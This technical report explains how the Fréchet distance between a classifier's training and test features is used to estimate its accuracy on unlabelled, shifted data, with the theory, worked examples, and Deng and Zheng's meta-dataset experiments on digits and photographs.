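# Predicting accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data from the Fréchet distance between training and test features

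## The problem, and how the Fréchet distance is computed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy on a dataset is the share of inputs it assigns correctly, and measuring it requires correct labels. New data usually come without labels and often differ from the training data. One proposed method estimates accuracy on the new data by comparing them with the training data. It summarises each dataset by the mean and covariance of its features, which are numbers the classifier computes for each input. It then calculates the Fréchet distance between the two summaries and converts that distance into an estimated accuracy, using a line fitted beforehand on datasets of known accuracy.

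The idea is that a classifier should do worse the further new data are from its training data. This is often true but sometimes badly wrong, so it helps to know exactly what the distance measures before looking at the evidence.

### The task

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, defines a predictor of classifier accuracy as a function that takes a classifier and a set of inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1. A perfect predictor returns the fraction of the set that the classifier gets right. Here, the person making the estimate has a trained classifier, its labelled training data and an unlabelled test set with the same classes. The estimate is a single figure for the whole test set and does not identify which inputs the classifier got wrong.

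Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, give the example of an X-ray classifier about to be used at a new hospital, where the staff would want to know how well it will do on their own scans. They could collect labels to find out, but this is slow and expensive. Labels can still be inadequate. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, point out that even a label for every car would not capture the full variety of light and weather in which a number-plate reader works.

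The usual way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data is to measure it on held-out labelled data and assume it will be the same. This works when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and the bias can be large. For twelve models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Guillory and colleagues found that using the original accuracy as the estimate gave an average error of 23 percentage points on image sets that other teams had gathered differently.

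### Kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its label y factorises as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y). In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Shimodaira introduced the idea in 2000, according to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns to detect sentiment in posts from one social media platform and is then used on another. A given post expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the mix of posts differs.

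Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in the class proportions p(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. A medical study with equal numbers of sick and healthy people has this kind of shift relative to the general population. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. For example, the same newspaper article is local news in one city and world news in another.

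The distinction matters because the Fréchet distance depends only on inputs. Under pure concept shift the inputs do not change, so the distance stays at zero, apart from sampling error, however far accuracy drops. No method that uses only unlabelled inputs can detect this drop. Under label shift the distance changes because a different mix of classes has a different average, even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each class. The method is most likely to work under covariate shift, but it can fail there too, because inputs can change a lot and still be easy to classify.

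In practice, the distinction between covariate shift and label shift is blurry. Damke and Hüllermeier treat the choice between them mostly as an assumption about whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. For example, a disease (the label) causes its symptoms (the input), so a change in how common the disease is looks like label shift.

### Features, means and covariances

The method compares features rather than raw images, which would be awkward to work with. Kilgour and Unterthiner (2019) note in *Audio and Visual Quality Measurement Using Fréchet Distance* that a colour picture of only 128 by 128 pixels consists of almost 50,000 numbers. Most differences between pixels also don't affect what the picture shows. A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and the features are the vector it produces at the penultimate layer, just before the class scores.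 This layer is the common choice, though Guillory and colleagues mention other options, such as the class scores or the output of earlier layers.

Suppose a dataset has n inputs with feature vectors f₁, …, fₙ, each of length d. Two summaries follow:

m = (1/n) Σ fᵢ

S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (fᵢ − m)(fᵢ − m)ᵀ

The mean vector m holds the average of each feature. The covariance matrix S is a d-by-d table whose diagonal holds the variance (squared standard deviation) of each feature. Its other entries measure how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. For ResNet-50, an image network with 2,048 features, the mean has 2,048 entries and the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct ones, which is a lot to estimate from a test set of a few thousand images.

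A Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the bell curve extended to many dimensions, where it forms a cloud with elliptical contours. Its mean and covariance determine it completely, so treating the features as Gaussian discards everything else about them, such as separate clusters for separate classes or long tails. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for doing this. They keep only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least extra structure. This supports choosing a Gaussian when nothing else is available, but it doesn't show that real features are Gaussian, and often they aren't.

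### The 2-Wasserstein distance and its Gaussian formula

The distance between two Gaussians comes from the theory of optimal transport, which began with Monge's question in 1781 of how to move a pile of earth into a pit of a different shape with the least effort. Replace the earth by probability and let the cost of moving a unit of it be the square of how far it travels. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W2, is the root of the smallest possible average cost. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, write it, for distributions μ and ν, as

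W2(μ, ν) = inf (E‖X − Y‖²)^(1/2)

where X follows μ, Y follows ν, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing the two. If each distribution is a single point, W2 is just the ordinary distance between the points.

For most distributions no formula gives this minimum and a computer has to search for it. Gaussians are an exception, and a short calculation shows why. For any pairing of X and Y,

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁) + Tr(S₂) − 2 Tr(K)

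Here Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and K is the covariance between X and Y. The two distributions fix every term on the right except K, which depends on the pairing. So the cheapest pairing is the one that makes Tr(K) as large as possible, and for Gaussians that maximum equals Tr((S₁S₂)^(1/2)). Substituting it gives the Fréchet distance, FD:

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^(1/2))

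The power 1/2 denotes a matrix square root, a matrix that gives S₁S₂ when multiplied by itself. Panaretos and Zemel use S₁^(1/2)S₂S₁^(1/2) inside the root instead of S₁S₂. The two products have the same eigenvalues, so the trace of the square root is the same, and their version is conveniently symmetric.

One case is easy to do by hand. Take a single feature that follows N(0, 1) in the training data and N(3, 4) in the test data, where the second number is the variance. The standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then

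FD = (0 − 3)² + 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 9 + 1 = 10

In one dimension, the covariance term is the squared difference of the standard deviations, here (1 − 2)² = 1. The definition gives the same result. Sending each value x to 3 + 2x turns the first bell curve into the second with the smallest average squared movement. Each value moves by 3 + x, and the average of (3 + x)² over N(0, 1) is 9 + 1 = 10.

The term ‖m₁ − m₂‖² measures how far the centre of the feature cloud has moved. The trace term measures how much the cloud's size, shape and orientation have changed. Orientation can change even when each feature looks the same on its own. For example, suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both datasets, but their correlation is 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test set. The product S₁S₂ is then 0.36 times the identity matrix, its square root is 0.6 times the identity, and FD = 4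 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.6.

When the features are not Gaussian, FD is a lower bound on the squared W2 between their actual distributions. This is because the expression above for E‖X − Y‖² holds for any distributions with those means and covariances, and Tr(K) can never exceed the Gaussian maximum. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) traces this result to Gelbrich in 1990. Two feature sets can differ a great deal and still have an FD of zero if their means and covariances match.

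### A squared quantity under the name of a distance

*The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions* (Dowson and Landau, 1982) gives a formula for d², and the distance is its square root. Much of the later work omits the square root but still calls the result the Fréchet distance. Deng and Zheng do this, as does *Detecting Domain Shift in Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (2024), and PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.frechet_distance* also returns the squared value. In this report, FD also means the squared distance.

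Because FD is a squared distance, it can violate the triangle inequality. Under a true distance, going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. But FD is 1 between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), 1 between N(1, 1) and N(2, 1), and 4 between N(0, 1) and N(2, 1). The squaring also affects any line fitted to the values. If the mean of the features drifts by 1, 2 and 3 units, FD rises to 1, 4 and 9, so accuracy that falls linearly with the drift will trace a curve when plotted against FD.

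### From a distance to an accuracy

The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Run the training data through the classifier, record the features, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Assemble a meta-dataset, which is a collection of labelled datasets with the same classes. Each member, called a sample set, counts as one data point with two values: its FD from the training data and the classifier's accuracy on it.
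3. Fit a regression, that is, a rule that predicts accuracy from FD.
4. Run the unlabelled test set through the same classifier, compute its FD from the training data, and read the predicted accuracy off the rule.

Only steps 2 and 3 use labels. Too few real datasets share the same classes and differ enough from each other to fill a meta-dataset, so researchers usually make sample sets by editing labelled images. The edited images keep their original labels, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

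In the simplest case the rule is a straight line, accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × FD, with w₁ negative. Least squares, the standard fitting method, gives the w₀ and w₁ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the line's predictions and the sample sets' actual accuracies. Guillory and colleagues fit the same kind of line to the accuracy gap, which is the drop in accuracy from the original data to the shifted data. They then subtract the predicted gap from the original accuracy to get the accuracy on the shifted data.

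Each line applies to only one classifier, because FD depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving the weights of the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes FD four times as large, so an FD of 50 may be mild for one network and severe for another.

Step 4 also assumes that the test set lies close to the line fitted to the sample sets, which cannot be checked in the earlier steps. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that they assume the image edits in the meta-dataset approximate real-world variation. If the edits do not, the line still gives an accuracy estimate, and nothing in the output shows that it is wrong.

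### Correlation and error

Studies of the method report two kinds of result, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other.

A correlation measures how closely FD and accuracy move together across a collection of datasets. Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted straight line accounts for. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks, so it is −1 whenever a larger FD always goes with a lower accuracy, even if the relationship is curved. Taking the square root of FD changes r but not ρ, because the ranks stay the same.

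The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) measure the size of the prediction errors. MAE is the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, ignoring sign. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large errors more weight. Both are in percentage points when accuracy is a percentage. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors are the same size. In one of Deng and Zheng's tests, predictions from a straight line were off by 0.82 points on one set of digits and 13.94 on another, giving an MAE of 7.38 and an RMSE of 9.87.

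An invented example shows how a high correlation can go with a poor prediction. Suppose four sample sets have FD values of 1, 4, 9 and 16 and accuracies of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent. Spearman's correlation is −1 and Pearson's is −0.98. The least-squares line is roughly accuracy = 89.5 − 1.94 × FD. If a test set has an FD of 25 and its true accuracy continues the pattern at 50 per cent, the line predicts 41 per cent, which is nine points too low. A line fitted to the square root of FD would have been exactly right, but nobody could have known that from the correlations alone. For a test set that didn't follow the pattern, the error could have been any size.

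### Origins

The name "Fréchet distance" comes from the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet and refers to two different distances, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces both. Fréchet's 1906 thesis defined a distance between curves, which computational geometers still use and explain as the length of the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog walk along two paths. The distance between probability distributions comes from a 1957 paper in which Fréchet studied a proposal by Paul Lévy based on pairing the values of two random quantities. In 1982, Dowson and Landau published the formula for Gaussians in many dimensions and showed that the square root of its covariance term is itself a proper distance between covariance matrices.

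The formula reached machine learning through image generation. In 2017 Heusel and colleagues used it to score generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. They passed real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, took the features from its last pooling layer, and computed the formula above. They named the result the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To test it, they damaged photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and a swirl, and FID rose with the amount of damage in every case. By 2019 Kilgour and Unterthiner had presented versions for audio and video, which replaced Inception with other pre-trained networks.

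FID rises steadily as images get worse, which makes it an obvious candidate for predicting a classifier's accuracy on them. It was designed to measure realism, and its developers compared it with human judgement. Adapting it to predict accuracy meant taking the features from the classifier under test and using a regression to convert the distance into a percentage. Zilly and colleagues related the distance to accuracy in 2019, and Deng and Zheng followed in 2020 with the meta-dataset and the fitted line.

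## What theory says about distance and accuracy

The line in Deng and Zheng's method slopes downwards, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. They cite research on domain adaptation, which studies how to train a classifier on one distribution (the source) and use it on another (the target). They conclude from it that a smaller difference between the two distributions leads to higher accuracy on the target. The theorem they rely on uses a distance other than FD and only limits how high the error can go. An argument based on the Wasserstein distance comes closer to FD, but it also gives only an upper limit on the error.

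### The domain-adaptation bound

The theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Deng and Zheng, in the appendix to *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, state it as

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + C

Here h is a classifier from some class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and the target. The divergence term, ½ d_HΔH, is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The last term, C, is the lowest total error (source plus target) that any single classifier in H can reach.

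The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that reaches C.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is also wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½ d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

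Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = C.

Deng and Zheng apply the bound with a fixed training set and classifier, so only the test set can change the right-hand side, and different test sets give different upper limits on the error. They don't derive anything about the Fréchet distance from this, but they "empirically observe" that accuracy falls as the distance rises.

The theorem's bound uses d_HΔH rather than FD, and the two distances behave differently. Half of d_HΔH is at most 1, while FD has no upper limit. Doubling every feature quadruples FD but leaves d_HΔH for linear classifiers unchanged, because every linear boundary in the original feature space has an equivalent one in the scaled space.

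The bound also gives only an upper limit on the target error. If the source error is 5 per cent, ½ d_HΔH is 0.4 and C is zero, the target error is at most 45 per cent, but it could still be 5 per cent.

Deng and Zheng expect C to be negligible. It depends on the target's labels, so nobody can compute it for an unlabelled test set, and it can differ from one test set to the next. It is large under a strong concept shift, because no single classifier can be accurate on both datasets.

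### A test on 12,000 trained models

A loose bound might still be useful if the error rose and fell with it. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) checked this in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on three collections: rotated handwritten digits, photographs from several sources, and pictures in several styles. For each choice of training data, they trained 100 networks with random settings, such as the learning rate, and tested each on kinds of image absent from its training data. They used half of the test images to compute the terms of the bound and the other half to measure the error.

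As well as d_HΔH, they estimated the H-divergence, a simpler related measure, by training a second classifier to tell training features from test features. The more often this classifier is right, the larger the divergence.

The bounds were mostly loose because the divergence was high. The joint error C (which Vedantam and colleagues call λ) was small, so one classifier on the same features could have handled both datasets. The training and test features were easy to tell apart, but the networks often did well anyway. In their two-dimensional example of this, a straight line completely separates the training points from the test points, so the divergence is high, but the boundary between the two classes runs in another direction and works for both sets.

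The rank correlations were weak too. The best version of the bound had an average Spearman correlation of 0.51 with test error, which fell to 0.15 without λ, a term that needs test labels. For the H-divergence, the corresponding figures were 0.22 and 0.03. The error on held-out training data, which includes no measure of shift, had a correlation of 0.71 with test error.

Noisy estimates could explain some of this, but probably not all. According to the appendix to *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, the estimate of d_HΔH for a single training source on the digits had a mean only about twice its standard deviation under resampling. That ratio was about 22 for the H-divergence, yet its correlation was the worst of the three.

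Vedantam and colleagues also tested a measure that, like FD, compares the means and covariances of the features. Its correlation with test error was only 0.10, but they compared many networks on a fixed test set, and different networks' features can have very different scales. The FD method avoids this problem because it fits a line for one network across many test sets. When they combined the measure with the held-out error and fitted separate weights for each test environment, the correlation rose to 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the held-out error alone. This suggests that means and covariances carry some information about accuracy, at least when the scale is fitted for each test environment.

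### From transport distance to risk

A more direct argument uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, which is the smallest average distance (not squared) needed to turn one distribution into another. "Risk" means the classifier's average loss over a dataset, where the loss is any score for how wrong a prediction is.

1. Let r(z) be the expected loss on inputs whose feature vector is z. Assume that r is the same function for the training data and the test data.
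2. Assume that r is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that |r(z) − r(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for any two feature vectors. In other words, the expected loss never changes faster than L per unit of distance.
3. Pair the training features Z with the test features Z′ in any way. The difference in risk is the average of r(Z′) − r(Z), so its size is at most L times the average of ‖Z − Z′‖.
4. This holds for every pairing, including the cheapest, for which the average distance is W1.
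5. An average of distances never exceeds the root of their mean square, so W1 ≤ W2.

Together these give

|R_test − R_train| ≤ L · W1 ≤ L · W2

Unlike the domain-adaptation bound, this one limits the change in both directions, but both of its assumptions are fairly strong. Step 1 assumes covariate shift in the features, which covariate shift in the inputs doesn't guarantee. If a network gives huskies and wolves the same features, the probability that such a feature vector belongs to a wolf depends on how common wolves are in the dataset, even if every photograph has an unambiguous label.

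Step 2 is a particular problem for accuracy because the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it can jump as z crosses the decision boundary. The expected loss has no jump at the boundary only if the two classes it separates are equally likely there. If the boundary is misplaced, no finite L exists, and the argument covers only a smoother loss. Even when a finite L exists, it may be very large for a deep network.

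### Why FD cannot replace W2 in the bound

The bound contains W2, but the method computes FD. For any two distributions, FD is at most W2², as explained in the previous section. Gelbrich (1990), in *On a Formula for the L2 Wasserstein Metric between Measures*, also showed that FD equals W2² for two Gaussians and, more generally, for two members of the same elliptical family.

You can draw a point from an elliptical distribution by moving a random length in a random direction, then stretching, rotating and shifting the result. The distribution of the length determines the family. Very long lengths are rare for a Gaussian and more common for Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Two datasets with different centres, sizes and orientations can belong to the same family, but a Gaussian and a Student's t do not.

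Ansari and Rüschendorf (2026), in *Quadratic Wasserstein transport for elliptical distributions*, worked out what is missing when the families differ. In the notation used here,

W2² = FD + Γ

where Γ is an extra transport cost that is positive whenever the length distributions differ. It can be large. Take a Gaussian and a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, both with the same mean and covariance, so that FD is zero. In one of their examples with 10 features and a total variance of 100, W2² is about 24. In another, with 100 features and a total variance of 10,000, it is about 3,300.

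The change in risk is at most L · W2. Because √FD is at most W2, the change in risk could still be larger than L√FD. A small FD therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in risk unless the training and test features belong to the same elliptical family.

The means and covariances give an upper bound on W2. Pairing the two feature sets at random gives an average squared distance of ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(S₁) + Tr(S₂), and W2², the smallest average over all pairings, can't exceed that. But this bound stays high even when the two datasets are identical, so it is of little use for identifying a harmless shift.

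Within one elliptical family, the bound becomes |R_test − R_train| ≤ L√FD, so when FD quadruples, the largest permitted change in risk only doubles. Even in this most favourable case, theory gives only an upper bound, and that bound is not linear in FD, so using a straight line in FD needs other support.

### Three shifts with the same FD

Even if the features are exactly Gaussian, so that FD equals W2², the distance can fail to determine accuracy, as an invented example shows.

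There are two independent features. In the training data, x₁ follows N(0, 5) and x₂ follows N(0, 1). The label depends only on x₁:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x₁))

The classifier predicts class 1 when x₁ is positive and the other class when it is negative. This is the best possible rule, with an accuracy of about 93.9 per cent. Nearly all its errors fall near x₁ = 0, where the two classes are almost equally likely. The three test sets below leave P(y | x) unchanged, so each is a pure covariate shift.

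| Change in the test data | Mean term of FD | Covariance term of FD | FD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.9% |
| Mean of x₂ moves by √5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 93.9% |
| Mean of x₁ moves by √5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 96.3% |
| x₁ is always 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Moving x₂ does not change accuracy, because neither the label nor the classifier depends on it. Moving the mean of x₁ raises accuracy a little, because fewer inputs then lie near the decision boundary. Fixing x₁ at 0 puts every input on the boundary and reduces accuracy to chance.

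Any rule that converts FD into accuracy must predict the same accuracy for these three test sets. The best compromise, about 73 per cent, is wrong by 23 percentage points on two of them. The Gaussian approximation does not cause this error, because the exact W2 is √5 for all three. A distance measures how far the features moved, but accuracy depends on where they moved relative to the decision boundary.

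The Lipschitz bound holds in every row but is useless here. The expected error at x is 1/(1 + e^(4|x₁|)), whose steepest slope is 1, so L = 1. The bound then allows accuracy to change by up to √5, or about 224 percentage points, which is more than the maximum possible change of 100.

### A bound that includes concept shift

All of this assumed that the relation between features and labels stays fixed. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, drop that assumption. Their bound is

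ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt

where ε now stands for average loss. The covariate term, S_cov, is close to W1 between the two sets of inputs, which can be raw data or features. It adds a small penalty that makes the best pairing unique. The concept term, S_cpt, uses the same pairing: for each source input and its partner in the target, take the distance between their label distributions, then average over all pairs. The constant L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, while L′ and L limit how fast the loss changes with the output and with the label.

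Earlier bounds compared the source and target label distributions at the same input. This fails when the target contains inputs of a kind that never occurs in the source, because the source has no label distribution there. Comparing matched pairs of inputs avoids this problem, but the concept term can then be positive even under pure covariate shift, because the two inputs in a pair usually differ and their label probabilities may differ too.

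The constants can be large. If a two-class model is trained with cross-entropy loss and its outputs stay between 0.01 and 0.99, Chen and Xia's formulas give L′ = 100 and L ≈ 4.6.

A test of the bound used data from a competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state, with about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. A small network was trained on the largest family and applied to the other 179, using absolute error as the loss, for which L and L′ are both 1. Across the families, the actual error tended to lie just below the bound.

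The bound is tight, but it can't be computed from unlabelled data alone, because the estimate of S_cpt uses the target's labels. It can help explain why a model failed on already labelled data. Someone with only an unlabelled test set can compute the covariate term but must guess S_cpt.

Chen and Xia's work also shows why people use FD even though the theory is about transport distances. With many features, two samples from the same distribution can appear far apart. Collecting more data barely helps, because this bias shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N inputs and d features. Chen and Xia correct the estimate using the distance between two halves of each sample. FD needs only means and covariances, which are easier to estimate but still subject to error.

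### Why no method works for every shift

A better bound could not remove Chen and Xia's need for target labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even someone who knows the exact source distribution, including labels, and the exact target distribution of inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y|x) for the target.

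Suppose two different versions of p(y|x) both fit everything that is known. Some classifier will have different accuracies under the two versions. Any estimator receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same number and be wrong in at least one of them.

So no estimator works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of two bell curves, one per class, whose proportions change between source and target. For a simpler example, suppose half the patients in the training data are sick, and that 80 per cent of sick patients and 40 per cent of healthy ones have a cough. A classifier that labels everyone with a cough as sick, and everyone else as healthy, is right 70 per cent of the time. At a new clinic, 72 per cent of patients have a cough, up from 60 per cent in the training data.

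Label shift would explain this if 80 per cent of the new patients were sick. The classifier's accuracy would then be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 76 per cent. Covariate shift would explain it equally well. Two thirds of the coughing patients would still be sick and three quarters of the others would still be healthy, so the accuracy would be 0.72 × 2/3 + 0.28 × 3/4, or 69 per cent. The unlabelled data and FD are identical in the two cases, but accuracy rises by six points under label shift and falls by one under covariate shift.

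The target accuracy has a definite value if we assume covariate shift, so that p(y|x) is the same in source and target, and if the target contains no kinds of input that are missing from the source. Garg and colleagues note that one can then find it by weighting each labelled source example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of how common its input is in the target to how common it is in the source. In the Gaussian example, these weights would give the right accuracy for the first two shifts, though not when x₁ is exactly 0, where the ratio doesn't exist. FD reduces the information in the weights about how the inputs shifted to one number, so it can fail even when the inputs determine the accuracy. But the ratio is hard to estimate for thousands of features, which is a practical reason to use something cruder.

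### What a fitted line assumes

The fitted line is only useful if the test set lies close to it, which requires the sample sets and the test set to combine harmful and harmless movement of the features in about the same way.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the meta-dataset consists of test sets in which x₁ is squeezed towards 0, with standard deviations of √5, 1, 0.5 and 0. FD is then 0, 1.5, 3.0 and 5, and accuracy is 93.9, 87.1, 77.8 and 50 per cent. Spearman's correlation between the two is −1, and the least-squares line is roughly accuracy = 98 − 8.7 × FD. The line predicts accuracy fairly well for new data squeezed in the same way, but for the test set in which x₂ moved by √5, it predicts 54 per cent when the true accuracy is 93.9.

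A meta-dataset made by moving only x₂ would lead to the opposite mistake. Accuracy would be the same in every sample set, so the line would be flat and would predict 93.9 per cent accuracy for the test set on which the classifier performs at chance. Both lines are for the same classifier, and FD is calculated correctly in both cases.

Garg and colleagues object to fitted regressions in general because the correlation between a measure of shift and accuracy can change with the kind of shift. Before deploying a model, people often don't know enough about the shift to choose sample sets that match the test set.

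They also demonstrated the problem using the difference of confidences (DoC) instead of FD. DoC is the drop in the classifier's average confidence between two datasets. They used BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, so that a test set can contain the same broad classes but with unseen subgroups. They fitted a line on shifted images of the subgroups used in training and applied it to the new subgroups. On a version with 17 classes of living things, the mean absolute error was 24.4 percentage points without the line and still 13.3 points with it.

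## Experiments that fit the distance to accuracy on synthetic shifts

Deng and Zheng fitted their rules on thousands of edited datasets and tested them on five real ones. On the edited datasets, accuracy fell steadily as FD rose. A straight line in FD was off by about 14 percentage points on two of the real datasets and by less than 6 points on the other three. A small neural network that also used the mean and covariance did much better. Theory gives only an upper limit on the error, so the evidence for a straight line comes from experiments like these.

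### Building the meta-dataset

The experiments covered two tasks: recognising handwritten digits and sorting photographs into 12 classes, such as bird, bus, dog and person. For the digits, Deng and Zheng used LeNet-5, a small image network trained on the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For the photographs, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to the 12 classes with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined each object.

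Each meta-dataset starts from one labelled seed set, which comes from the same source as the training data but shares no images with it. The seed set is the MNIST test set for digits and the COCO validation set for photographs.

Every sample set is an edited copy of the whole seed set. The first edit keeps the object and replaces its background. The object is easy to separate in MNIST because the digit stands out from a plain background, and in COCO the outlines show where each object ends. The new backgrounds in each sample set are random patches from a single, randomly chosen COCO photograph.

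The second step applies three edits chosen at random from six: rotating the image by up to 30 degrees either way, shifting it by up to 150 pixels, stretching its contrast, and changing its brightness, colour or sharpness. Some edits are severe. The brightness setting, for example, runs from 0.1 to 1.9, where 0 is a black image and 1 is the original.

Deng and Zheng made 3,000 sample sets for digits, with 2,000 for fitting and 1,000 for validation. For photographs they made 1,600, with 1,000 for fitting and 600 for validation. This takes a lot of computing, since 3,000 edited copies of MNIST's 10,000 test images come to 30 million images. *COCO Setup*, a note by Simon4Yan that accompanies the released code, mentions complaints that the COCO version is slow and offers ready-made sets with new backgrounds as a shortcut.

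### A line and a small network

The first regressor is the straight line in FD described earlier.

The second is a small neural network with three inputs: FD, the mean vector of the sample set's features, and a compressed version of their covariance matrix. The full matrix has d² entries for d features, which is too many to learn from when there are only a few thousand sample sets. The network therefore reduces each row i of the matrix to one number,

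σᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where the weights cⱼ are the same for every row and the network learns them during training. This leaves d numbers for the covariance, d for the mean and one for FD, or 2d + 1 in total.

The released code, *Meta set*, contains a slightly more elaborate network for digits, where d is 128. This network computes 32 weighted sums per row and then combines them. It has about 14,600 adjustable weights, compared with two for the line.

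The extra inputs matter because FD gives only the size of a shift, while the mean and covariance also give its direction. The three test sets in the earlier Gaussian example had equal FD but different means and covariances, so a network with these inputs could in principle learn to predict a different accuracy for each.

### Correlation on the edited sets

Across the sample sets, Spearman's correlation between FD and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs. Deng and Zheng repeated the photograph experiment with two other image networks, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, and found correlations of −0.94 and −0.95. The range of FD differed between networks, but accuracy fell as FD rose for all of them.

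These correlations are strong, but the variation is artificial. All the sample sets for one task contain the same objects in the same proportions and differ only in their backgrounds and edits. Real datasets can also differ in dog breeds, camera angles or the mix of classes, and a correlation across edited copies of one dataset doesn't show how these differences affect accuracy.

### Results on five real datasets

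For digits, the real test sets were SVHN, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and USPS, handwritten digits from American mail. For photographs, they were images of the 12 classes from Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet.

Deng and Zheng also tried a much simpler method that needs no meta-dataset. It counts a prediction as correct if the classifier's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, and uses the share of such predictions as the estimated accuracy.

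The table gives the true and predicted accuracies in per cent, and the RMSE for each task in percentage points.

| Method | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet | RMSE, digits | RMSE, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.46 | 64.08 | 86.13 | 93.40 | 88.83 | – | – |
| Threshold 0.7 | 10.09 | 43.60 | 88.34 | 93.28 | 90.17 | 18.11 | 1.49 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 7.97 | 37.22 | 84.32 | 90.78 | 86.50 | 22.66 | 2.28 |
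| Threshold 0.9 | 7.03 | 32.94 | 78.61 | 87.71 | 81.33 | 25.59 | 6.96 |
| Line in FD | 26.28 | 50.14 | 83.87 | 79.77 | 83.19 | 9.87 | 8.62 |
| Network | 27.52 | 64.11 | 87.76 | 89.39 | 91.82 | 1.46 | 3.04 |

The entry for ImageNet at a threshold of 0.7 differs between versions of the work. It is 94.67 in the conference paper and 90.17 in Deng and Zheng (2020), *Are Labels Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* Only 90.17 is consistent with the RMSE of 1.49 in both versions.

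The network has a much lower RMSE than the line on both tasks. A threshold of 0.7 beats both on photographs, with an RMSE of 1.49 compared with 3.04 for the network and 8.62 for the line, but does far worse than either on digits.

Deng and Zheng object that the threshold method depends too much on the choice of threshold, and that nobody can choose the best one without test labels. Their appendix supports the first point. Deng and Zheng tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 there, and the best for digits was 0.5, with an RMSE of 8.13, while the best for photographs was between 0.7 and 0.75. (The appendix has an RMSE of 2.49 for photographs at 0.7, where the main table has 1.49, but both are lower than the network's.)

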